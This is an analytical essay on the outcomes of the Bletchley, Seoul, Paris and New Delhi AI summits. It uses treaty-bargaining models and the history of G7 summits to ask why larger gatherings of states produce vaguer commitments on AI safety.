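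The statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing the risks to the reliability of information.

The New Delhi declaration places fewer demands on states than any earlier text. It has seven themes, with products such as a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, and guidance on retraining workers. Governments mostly "take note of" these products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without promising to follow it. In the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, "take note of" appears six times, "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The Asia Group says so many governments signed because non-binding frameworks made it easier for very different countries to agree. This is more convincing than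 its description of the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access to AI.

Fortune pointed out that the declaration calls for fair access to AI but does not address the fact that a few countries and companies own the computing power. The magazine estimated that the US and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The charter did not require governments that endorsed it to share any of this infrastructure.

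The AI companies again went further than the governments. The Asia Group names eleven firms that backed the New Delhi commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Indian developers. They agreed to publish, by the next summit, anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve their tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

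Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the language pledge "clear, albeit nonbinding" and a massive step forward, but worried that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could translate an English medical test into an Indian language and report the score, though the test might miss the questions Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Bhatia and colleagues wanted independent evaluators and regular publication of the results, neither of which is in the pledge as The Asia Group and Fortune describe it.

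The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that risks discussed in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control, were missing from the official outcome. Both are right about the text. There are two pledges, but neither is about preventing severe harm, which was the purpose of the Seoul commitments.

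### What governments and companies did afterwards

Governments did more to set up safety institutes than they had promised. The British institute opened on the second day of the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By the time of the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up institutes too, and the EU had an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Five of the eleven members of the leaders' group had therefore acted within seven months, although the testing statement had only mentioned investing in public testing. Bletchley probably encouraged the later institutes, but it was not the only cause of the British one, because the Frontier AI Taskforce had already been building its team for four months.

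Computer Weekly wrote during the Seoul summit that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. It cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. This supports a sceptical reading of the testing statement, which contained no such specific commitment from the companies.

Yoshua Bengio's scientific report went better. He had an interim one ready for Seoul, where the ministers asked for the final version before the next summit, and he met that deadline. Researchers were still using the report in April 2026, when Bhatia and colleagues cited it for evidence that AI systems perform worse in languages other than English.

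The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds led to much less. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as a first step towards global standards. Nine months later, the Paris statement neither set thresholds nor mentioned any proposals for them.

The companies' compliance is the easiest to measure because they had committed to publishing a document. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16 companies just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what all 20 have published and is the best count available. It comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

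| | Original 16 companies | Four that joined in February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Published something related | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Published no framework | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The two companies in the middle row are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The original signatories with no framework are Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework on METR's list. Zhipu's chief executive welcomed the agreement in 2024 and stressed the importance of "robust safety measures".

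METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found twelve in December 2025. So most companies that were going to publish did so around the deadline, and companies without a framework in March still had none in December.

Some companies would have published frameworks without Seoul. Anthropic's first dates from September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI adopted one later that year. But METR compared the policies of only three companies in August 2024 and of twelve the following March. That increase is good evidence that the deadline changed what companies did.

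The frameworks are weaker than the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised commitments so vague that outsiders cannot predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that copied the best current practice on every point would score 54 per cent, triple the median of about 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly concluded that newer frameworks from five large developers were fuller but still had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

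For the New Delhi pledges, the deadline is the Geneva summit in June 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

### What changed from one summit to the next

The small summits at Bletchley and Seoul produced the most detailed promises, and the large ones in Paris and New Delhi produced the vaguest. It is hard to tell whether growth weakened the texts, because the hosts changed several things at once each time, and some of those changes had nothing to do with size.

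| | Bletchley Park to Seoul | Seoul to Paris | Paris to New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | same leaders' group, but by video; fewer ministers | many more states and a leaders' plenary | a public exhibition around the leaders' meeting |
| Host | UK, then South Korea with the UK | France | India |
| Theme | safety, then safety with innovation and inclusivity | public interest, jobs, culture and the environment | development and access |
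| US president | Biden | Biden, then Trump | Trump |
| US position on the main text | signed both | signed, then refused | refused, then endorsed |
| Chinese position on the main text open to it | signed, then did not | did not sign, then signed | signed both |
| Detail of the governments' texts | slightly greater | less | less |

Bletchley and Seoul are the closest thing to a clean comparison of formats. The same ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' texts at both summits, the US administration was the same, and only six months had passed. Seoul produced more precise promises even though the leaders met by video, but the switch to video cannot have caused the added precision. The Seoul Declaration already refers to the companies' commitments, so the British and South Korean governments must have secured those before the leaders finished their call. The ministers, who wrote the most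 detailed government text, met in person. The companies and ministers also had the Bletchley texts to build on.

Between Seoul and Paris, the number of states rose and the promises became vaguer, which fits the simple reading that larger summits produce vaguer promises. But the French government had chosen a different subject in the summer of 2024, when Biden was still president, so even a smaller meeting in Paris might have dropped the Seoul thresholds. The US, home to most of the leading developers, then changed president and refused to sign the Paris statement.

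Carnegie Endowment describes a steady shift in focus across the four summits, from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world impact. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) places the shift at New Delhi and groups Paris with the summits that emphasised safety. The texts support Carnegie's account, since the main decisions in Paris concerned a public-interest platform, energy and jobs.

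The New Delhi declaration was probably weaker than the Paris statement because it left out wording that the US had reportedly disliked. The Paris statement mentions the United Nations, gender equality and sustainable development, and the New Delhi declaration mentions none of these. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, still rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech, according to Fortune, but he could support the declaration because it created no oversight. India also wanted a long list of signatories, which favoured weaker wording. New Delhi drew several hundred thousand more visitors than Paris, but they are unlikely to have weakened the declaration, since officials negotiated it without them.

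The rivalry between the US and China also changed what each country wanted from a summit. At Bletchley, the UK got both to agree to one text about shared dangers. In New Delhi, the US encouraged other countries to build on American technology, and India joined Pax Silica, which The Asia Group says aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. Some of the more concrete cooperation thus happened outside the summit text, among countries that already trusted each other.

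The four summits allow only three comparisons between consecutive summits, and the host and theme changed each time. Any explanation based on size therefore fits the record about as well as one based on theme. Size and theme are also hard to separate in principle, because hosts choose them together. France, for example, wanted to attract countries that were missing from earlier AI initiatives, so it picked subjects those countries cared about. New Delhi is the only summit that had an open exhibition, so a precise text from the next large public summit would overturn most conclusions about openness.

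Comparing two groups at the same summit keeps the host, date and US administration constant, but the evidence is mixed on whether smaller groups produce more specific texts. At Bletchley, a leaders' group of ten countries and the EU produced a more specific text than all 28 countries and the EU had the day before. In Seoul, the larger group's text was more specific. The ministers' statement, with 27 countries and the EU, described particular dangers and set a date, while the leaders' call, with eleven participants, did neither. Leaders often leave detail to their ministers, so rank may explain the Seoul result better than group size does.

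### Whether small numbers explain the companies' promises

The small number of companies in Seoul does not by itself explain their detailed promises, because other small groups in the series promised less. Ten companies joined the Bletchley testing statement and promised nothing specific. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies, including most of the same ones, promised to publish frameworks and, in extreme cases, to stop developing a model. The Seoul leaders' group had eleven members and agreed only on an ambition. Four more companies joined the company commitments in 2025 and accepted the existing text, so the larger number did not weaken it.

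The firmest promises were ones that a single organisation could carry out alone. Amazon or Cohere can write and publish a safety framework without waiting for anyone else. The British government could likewise set up its institute with its own staff and commission a scientific report by itself, even though other countries nominated advisers. But governments need a law to stop a company from releasing a model, and shared thresholds require many governments to agree. The ministers' thresholds depended on 27 governments, the EU and the companies, and no joint text followed.

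The companies also gave up little by signing. Several already had a framework or were writing one, they could set their own thresholds, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed their promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Laws have since put some pressure on companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks in 2026 as compliance deadlines approached in the US and the EU.

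## Why larger groups of states tend to agree on less, and when they do not

Four summits are too few to show whether size weakened the texts. International relations scholars have studied the same question in treaties on trade, fisheries and pollution, of which there are hundreds. Many of these scholars expect a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement that includes more states requires less of each one. They give several reasons, each of which depends on conditions that the AI summits only partly meet.

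### More parties, more pairs

A group of N governments contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, any of which may disagree. The 11 parties to the Seoul Declaration formed 55 pairs, and the 29 original parties to the Bletchley Declaration formed 406. The 60 signatories in Paris formed 1,770 pairs, and the 92 in New Delhi formed 4,186. The New Delhi declaration had about eight times as many parties as Seoul's, but 76 times as many pairs.

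The number of possible groupings grows even faster. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) quotes an earlier estimate that fifty states could form over two million five-state agreements. Gilligan thinks such figures make bargaining look harder than it is, because one state can propose a text to all the others, and each only has to decide whether it prefers that text to no agreement.

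In rough outline, summit hosts write a draft, send it round and collect comments, so the number of conversations grows in proportion to the number of governments. Blocs reduce the work further. The 27 EU governments discussed the Paris statement among themselves, which involved 351 pairs. If the EU counts as a single party, the 60 signatories become 33 parties, which form 528 pairs. The total is 879 pairs, about half the 1,770 that 60 separate signatories would form.

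Larger groups still take longer to negotiate, and a summit has a fixed date. Officials who run out of time can delete a disputed sentence more easily than they can repair it. A larger group also brings more subjects to the talks. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called the New Delhi summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and predicted during the summit that it would produce no meaningful agreement on governance.

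### The least willing state

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a simpler explanation in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious programme" is that, where all the significant parties must consent, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, lists the law's three assumptions: decisions must be unanimous, governments choose whatever they expect to serve them best, and each cares only about its own gains.

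Governments often decide by unanimity or consensus even when the formal rules do not specify it. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental agreements in which governments decided this way in 79 per cent of cases, although the rules specified it in only 47 per cent. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes a well-known example of the result. Governments around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

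A toy model shows how quickly the least willing party's position can fall as a group grows. Each government has a willingness drawn at random between 0 (it will accept no commitment) and 1 (it will accept the strongest one on offer), with every value equally likely. Everyone must consent, so the strength of the text is the lowest number in the group. One government's number is above x with probability 1 − x, and all N numbers are above x with probability (1 − x)^N. Adding up that probability over every x from 0 to 1 gives the average lowest number, 1/(N + 1).

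| Text | Parties | Pairs | Average lowest willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 11 | 55 | 0.083 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 29 | 406 | 0.033 |
| Paris statement | 60 | 1,770 | 0.016 |
| New Delhi declaration | 92 | 4,186 | 0.011 |

The average falls most while the group is still small. It is 0.5 for a single government and already below 0.1 for a group of 11. Going from 60 parties to 92 lowers it by less than 0.006, so on this reasoning a host that has invited 60 states loses almost nothing by inviting 30 more.

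The example makes several unrealistic assumptions. It treats governments as independent of each other, although EU members agree on a common position and allies often act together. It draws the guests at random, whereas the UK chose the ten countries in its leaders' group because they already cooperated. It puts every disagreement on one scale, although the American and British objections in Paris differed in kind. It also fixes each government's willingness to agree in advance, so nobody can persuade or compensate a reluctant state.

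The least realistic assumption is that every government has to sign. Suppose 100 governments attend a summit and the host will publish the text even if 40 of them decline, as roughly happened in Paris. The text then has to satisfy only the 41st least willing government, whose average willingness is 41/101, or 0.41, about five times the figure for a group of 11 that must agree unanimously. The Paris statement was nowhere near five times as demanding as the Seoul Declaration, so the size of the meeting cannot have been the only limit on it.

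According to Hovi and Sprinz, Underdal himself later made a similar correction, accepting that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force after the United States had rejected it, and France published its summit statement without the American signature.

A state with a veto may pretend to be less willing to agree than it is. *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, a news item from the Finnish business school Hanken, gives the example of Turkey, which took a tough public line before NATO voted on admitting Finland and Sweden. The two countries lifted arms embargoes and adopted counter-terrorism policies that Turkey wanted, and the United States authorised a sale of fighter jets. A state has much less to bargain with when its signature is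 welcome but not required.

Hovi and Sprinz add that unanimity can also protect ambitious rules. If a rule stays in force until every state agrees to end it, the most enthusiastic state can keep it in place. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could stop the Council from lifting them.

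The AI summits lack this ratchet, because each host starts a new text and nothing from the last one carries over automatically. The French government could leave the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds out of its statement without anyone's permission. Underdal assumed that, without a new agreement, each state would do as it liked, which describes the summits better than the EU or the Security Council.

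The order of proposals matters too. If two states would each accept either a strong text or a weak one rather than have none, the text proposed last is the one they adopt. When the weak text comes up first, the state that prefers the strong one can reject it, knowing that the other will accept the strong text next. A host that sends out a final version shortly before the deadline, with no room for amendments, is also making the last proposal, but this gives it an advantage only with governments that would rather sign that version than have no text.

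### Free riding

States may also stay outside an agreement to enjoy its benefits without contributing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so each country takes part only while that serves its interests. He concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource at stake.

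FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked version of his model in which ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. If q is a country's own cut and Q is the total, each country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, with w = 10 and c = 0.25. Each unit of pollution cut is therefore worth 10 to every country, but only the country that makes the cut bears the cost, which rises with the square of the amount it cuts.

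A country acting alone cuts w/c = 40 units. If three countries sign a treaty, they choose the cuts that are best for the three as a group, so each cuts three times as much, or 120 units. Non-signatories still cut 40 units.

| Signatories | Cut by each | Net benefit per signatory | Net benefit per outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
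| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Membership settles at three. A third country earns 4,600 whether it joins the first two or stays out, and the model assumes that it joins. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. An agreement that started with all ten would not hold, because a country that left would earn 32,600 as the only outsider. The remaining signatories would punish it by cutting less, but one country's departure changes their own best choice only slightly, so the punishment is too mild to deter it from leaving.

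The three-country treaty achieves 12 per cent of the possible gain. It has three members however many countries share the problem, unless there are only two, in which case both sign. But the treaty achieves a smaller share of the gain as more countries are involved. Running the same equations gives 100 per cent for three countries, 45 per cent for five and 3 per cent for 20.

This result depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Under other assumptions, a stable treaty can include anything from no countries to all of them, although large numbers join only when full cooperation would gain little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. It is also unclear which three of ten identical countries would join, since each would rather be one of the seven that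 stay out. Real countries differ, and those with the most to gain are the most likely to sign.

### When states can promise different things

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from an assumption many scholars leave unstated, that every member must adopt the same policy. He illustrates this with 11 states ranked by how much pollution they want to allow. If all of them vote on a single limit, the sixth state's preference wins. If only the five greenest join, the third state's stricter preference wins, so adding the more reluctant states weakens the limit for everyone.

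He then models a treaty in which each state can accept a different limit. One state proposes the treaty and offers each of the others terms just good enough for it to sign and comply. In his example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and the more reluctant fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. With all five in the treaty, the proposer emits about 0.51, the next three 0.11 each and the reluctant state 1.34, for a total of about 2.2.

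The treaty is shallower without the reluctant state. The proposer then emits about 0.47 units, the other three members 0.33 each and the outsider its full 2, for a total of about 3.5. The four members together emit 1.47 units, compared with 0.84 when the fifth state joins. They cut more when it joins because they benefit from its smaller cut, and the proposer can ask for more in return.

Gilligan's conclusion depends on the demanding assumption that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining starts again. Without that rule, the reluctant state would stay out, because it does better as a free rider. Gilligan's treaty therefore depends on unanimity, which in Underdal's account produces weak agreements.

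Some treaties let members adopt different policies, and others require a common one. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol allowed members different levels of emissions. The European Community's members adopted a common external tariff, so some of them had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. Gilligan notes that arguments about breadth and depth have been common in European integration but hardly arose during the founding of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947.

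Summit declarations on AI are closer to the common tariff, since every signatory endorses the same text. Governments with no large AI developer in their country sign the same line on testing as governments able to inspect a frontier model, so wording that suits both is likely to be general. A declaration could instead ask states with developers to test models before release, and ask the others to report incidents and refuse to shelter companies that avoid testing. Extra signatories would then have no reason to weaken the first group's promises.

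Governments can also pay reluctant states to join, which scholars call a side payment. The Montreal Protocol has a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, that helps poorer members phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Side payments can also work indirectly. Hovi and Sprinz describe how EU governments in the 1980s wanted to limit pollution from large power plants, which the UK opposed. The governments in favour compensated the UK's allies until the UK was the only opponent, and it gave in despite having a veto.

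### What the treaty records show

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether countries are less likely to ratify demanding treaties. They coded 211 global environmental treaties and protocols for features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and financial or technical aid. They counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006, adjusting for its subject and how long it had been open.

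| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Aid for any member | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |
| Way of settling disputes | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Only the first row clearly supports the expected trade-off. Specific targets reduced participation, but treaties with monitoring and enforcement attracted no fewer countries than treaties without them. The researchers concede that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may have existed only on paper. They also suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious, which would explain why fewer countries joined them.

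The 648 per cent increase, to about seven and a half times as many ratifications, probably overstates the effect of aid. Negotiators are most likely to offer aid to developing countries when a treaty needs nearly every country to join, and some of these treaties would have attracted many members without aid.

The larger limitation is that the test measures only whether a finished text attracts members. It cannot detect a target that officials dropped to get everyone to agree. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off may exist during bargaining and that they probably underestimate how much specific targets deter states. The bargaining stage matters most for a summit, where governments negotiate the text and endorse it within weeks.

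Evidence from trade, under an organisation that decides by consensus, points the other way. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) compares imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012 to estimate how much membership of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased trade. With ten members, the GATT raised trade between them by about 20 per cent. Once it had about 60, in the mid-1960s, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The WTO's effect was nearly 50 per cent in 1995, when it had 98 members, and had faded by about 2005, when it had roughly 148.

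Bearce and colleagues explain the decline by the habit of consensus. Any member could block new rules, and under the GATT the losing side in a dispute could block the ruling. Their finding for the WTO held up under another statistical method, but their finding for the GATT did not. Later members also differed from the founders, so growth may not have caused the whole decline. The WTO began with about 100 members, yet it was deeper than the GATT. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to American and European pressure on the other members.

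### Texts that bind nobody

All these models assume that signing imposes a burden. A country that joins Barrett's treaty has to cut pollution, so staying out saves it money. A government can sign a summit declaration without changing any of its policies, so it gains almost nothing by staying out. Free riding is therefore a poor explanation for refusing to sign, but a more plausible one for failing to do the work afterwards. The Seoul ministers' unfinished risk thresholds fit this, since each government would have had to do some of the work while others got most of the benefit.

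The pull of the least willing state is the most likely of the three to affect a non-binding text. Governments care about wording even when it has no legal force, as the American conditions and the British objections in Paris showed. A host must then choose between its preferred wording and the signatures of reluctant states. The United States did not sign the text France insisted on, but it signed India's milder one. The law of the least ambitious programme applies when a host considers a reluctant state indispensable, and far less when the host is willing to publish without it.

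States should also find it easier to be specific when a text has no legal force. Bernauer and colleagues attribute the effect of numerical targets to the costs of carrying them out, the loss of flexibility and the damage to a country's reputation if it misses them. A voluntary text lowers at least the first two, which may have helped the Seoul ministers to be more specific than the smaller leaders' group.

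### Whether a few AI powers are enough

Barrett's result depends on how many countries cause a problem, which may be far fewer than attend a meeting about it. Few countries cause the problems of frontier AI, since the United States and China have most of the leading developers and computing power. If only two countries caused a problem, both would sign in Barrett's model, and 90 others would not need to attend.

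Several proposals build on this idea. Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing the states that negotiate on advanced AI by criteria such as national capabilities, concentration of expert talent and legal authority over the leading developers. They warn that a wider agenda could bring in many more technology companies and draw the talks into disputes over subjects such as social media. Chatham House considers any global agreement without Washington and Beijing a non-starter, and proposes developing solutions in small expert or regional meetings before taking them to large ones. Economists have made a similar case about climate change. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that talks among the twenty or so largest emitters would help, but that dividing the UN's members into smaller blocs would not.

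That last distinction matters for the summits because a small group can still leave out a country it needs. The leaders' groups at Bletchley and in Seoul could agree on testing Western models, but they did not include China, so none of their promises covered Chinese developers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fullest proposal for a deal led by two powers. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of the council in charge, partly because an agreement is easier to amend when few parties have to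 consent.

Yet Scher and colleagues do not think that two countries could make the halt last. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Their draft agreement bans clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Two governments might write this agreement, but a limit this strict would need nearly every country to take part, because a company could set up a cluster of that size almost anywhere.

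Scher and colleagues expect other states to follow the two powers in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar incentives, including a shared research laboratory and a body that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would make staying out expensive. Some governments might still resist. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that Russia, Iran and a few others reject multilateral AI governance and that many UN members are indifferent to it, while the two leading powers support it selectively and reluctantly. Countries left out of the negotiation may also deny that a few powers have the right to decide for them.

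Limiting a group to two states does not guarantee agreement either. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. They justify using only two players by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent. Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

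The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they think the harm would be very large by comparison, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be small, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, either the leader pauses while the country behind tries to overtake it, or each would rather pause than race as long as the other pauses too, but fears being the only one to stop.

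Concessions could help states reach agreement when one is well ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the AI race might still gain by joining a treaty, given plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the danger of the race. If it would not gain, the weaker state could offer it better terms. Such offers are easier to arrange between two governments than among 90.

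A non-binding text could help most where both states would pause if they trusted each other. Neither would then gain by breaking the agreement, so they need confidence in each other more than penalties. A joint statement could provide some of that confidence, and a shared warning such as the Bletchley Declaration could make a catastrophe seem worse to both sides. But a government that feared being the only one to stop would want evidence that the other had stopped, as well as its signature, so Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each check the other's compliance independently.

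## What changes when leaders attend, meet in person or meet behind closed doors

Besides a summit's size, the host chooses whether to invite national leaders or ministers, whether they meet in person, and how much of the talks outsiders can see. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has tried many of these combinations since its leaders first met in 1975. Its declarations, like those of the AI summits, have no legal force, so it is a closer comparison than treaties on trade and pollution. British and American archives have also begun to open the early files, so historians can compare what the leaders announced with what they said in private.

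### Rambouillet and the growth of the G7

In April 1973 the finance ministers of the United States, Britain, France and Germany met in the White House Library. They went on meeting in private, usually without papers or staff, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The G7 summits*, an account based on declassified files. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France and Helmut Schmidt of West Germany preferred these sessions to the large formal meetings of the International Monetary Fund. When they became president and chancellor, they wanted something similar for heads of government, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

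Giscard planned to invite five leaders to the Château de Rambouillet, near Paris, in November 1975, but Italy insisted on a sixth place. Foreign and finance ministers came too, partly because of fears that leaders would lack the expertise, according to the G7 Research Group. The French also wanted to keep Canada out. *The Economic Summit at Rambouillet, June 1975–January 1976*, a State Department collection from the Office of the Historian, records that US President Gerald Ford wrote to Giscard on Canada's behalf. Giscard still refused to include Canada.

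The G7 Research Group's *Rambouillet Summit* lists four people each for France, Germany and Italy: the leader, the foreign minister, the finance minister and a sherpa. If the other three countries did the same, the delegations had 24 members in total, about as many as sat at one Bletchley roundtable. French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing lodged everyone except the heads of government inconveniently far from the château. Each participant could put one item on the agenda, but the fourth session had no agenda or notetaker. The British record of that session relies on Prime Minister Harold Wilson's notes.

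The leaders' emissaries had prepared the conclusions beforehand, including the wording on currencies, so the meeting was less spontaneous than it looked. France wanted a return to fixed exchange rates but had to settle for a declaration of common interest in stable ones. Diplomats still considered the declaration a significant achievement.

Neither Giscard nor Schmidt seems to have wanted an annual event. Less than six months later, in an election year, Ford proposed another summit, and European leaders suspected him of playing to American voters. Canada joined at that second meeting, in Puerto Rico, and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, joined in London in 1977, according to Garavini's *The Battle for the Participation of the European Community in the G7*.

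The quarrel over the Community's place took up much of the preparation for the London summit. European leaders lost their tempers over it at a dinner in Rome, and Giscard boycotted the opening dinner in Downing Street because Roy Jenkins, the president of the European Commission, was there. The leaders gave little thought to what the summit should do until April, a month before it opened, and by then it was too late for a substantial agreement.

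Membership changed little afterwards. Russia took part fully from 1998 until 2014, when the other leaders refused to attend a summit in Sochi because of Russia's actions in Ukraine, according to the G7 Research Group. The workload grew much faster, as officials kept adding subjects and the declarations became longer and less focused. By 1997 leaders were bringing larger teams of advisers and press aides, and some worried that the meetings had lost their intimacy, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *G7 Summit 1997*.

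The British prime minister Tony Blair tried to reverse this at Birmingham in 1998, the first of these summits where leaders met without their ministers. In *Impressions of the Birmingham Summit*, Bayne (1998), a former British diplomat, reported that the main declaration was ten pages long, half the usual length, and that the leaders made real progress on crime and on debt relief for poor countries. But foreign and finance ministers had issued 41 pages of documents the week before. Bayne concluded that the drawback of the leaders' freedom was "an ever-expanding G8 apparatus".

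The AI summits have grown mainly by adding states and events, whereas the G7 added subjects and officials. At both, leaders can discuss two or three questions properly only if someone else has dealt with the rest, whether or not their agreements are legally binding. The Paris statement had six priorities and the New Delhi declaration seven themes, and each summit gave its leaders one plenary.

### How a leader's presence can produce a deal

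A leaders' meeting gives officials a deadline they cannot easily miss. All the leaders are embarrassed if it produces nothing, so each sends a personal representative, or sherpa, months ahead to make sure there is something to announce. Leaders can also trade a concession by one ministry for a foreign concession that benefits another, which a single minister rarely has the authority to do. Breaking a promise is more damaging for a leader who made it in public.

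*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes how these steps worked together at the G7 summit in Bonn in July 1978. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies and so revive everyone else's. The Germans complained that Americans imported too much oil and neglected the falling dollar. Finance ministers alone could hardly have settled this, since the German concession concerned the budget and the American one concerned energy.

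Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output. US President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda, Japan's prime minister, promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Putnam judges that the governments carried out virtually the whole package. His judgment is slightly generous to Carter, who in April 1979 announced a gradual decontrol that would run until October 1981, after the next presidential election.

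Putnam, a political scientist, explains the deal as a "two-level game", in which each leader bargains with other governments and with domestic groups at the same time. In each country, a minority within the government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. Some of Schmidt's own officials favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the Finance Ministry and the central bank. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil. An insider at Japan's finance ministry attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while an official at the trade ministry guessed half and half.

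Bonn shows that governments can keep specific promises without a treaty, but the AI declarations lack most of what made Bonn work. Every signatory endorses the same words and gets nothing specific from the others, so a leader has no concession to show opponents at home. A comparable bargain on AI might offer access to computing power in return for rules on testing, two matters that different ministries usually handle, but none of the four summits attempted one.

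The companies that made commitments in Seoul are a closer parallel. Their safety staff can use an outside promise much as Schmidt's officials used American pressure. Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits, with heads of state involved, empowered safety teams in this way. The timing of the companies' safety frameworks fits this argument, though some contributors to their memo had organised summits themselves.

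### When leaders add little

Carter's sherpa and Schmidt had outlined the Bonn deal in early April, so the four plenary sessions in July had little drama. A summit can succeed even if officials settle its text in advance, but it runs into trouble when they have nothing to trade. James Callaghan, who hosted the London summit of 1977, admitted to Carter the following year that its targets and promises had achieved little. Less than a week before the London summit opened, senior British ministers were still asking each other what message it should send.

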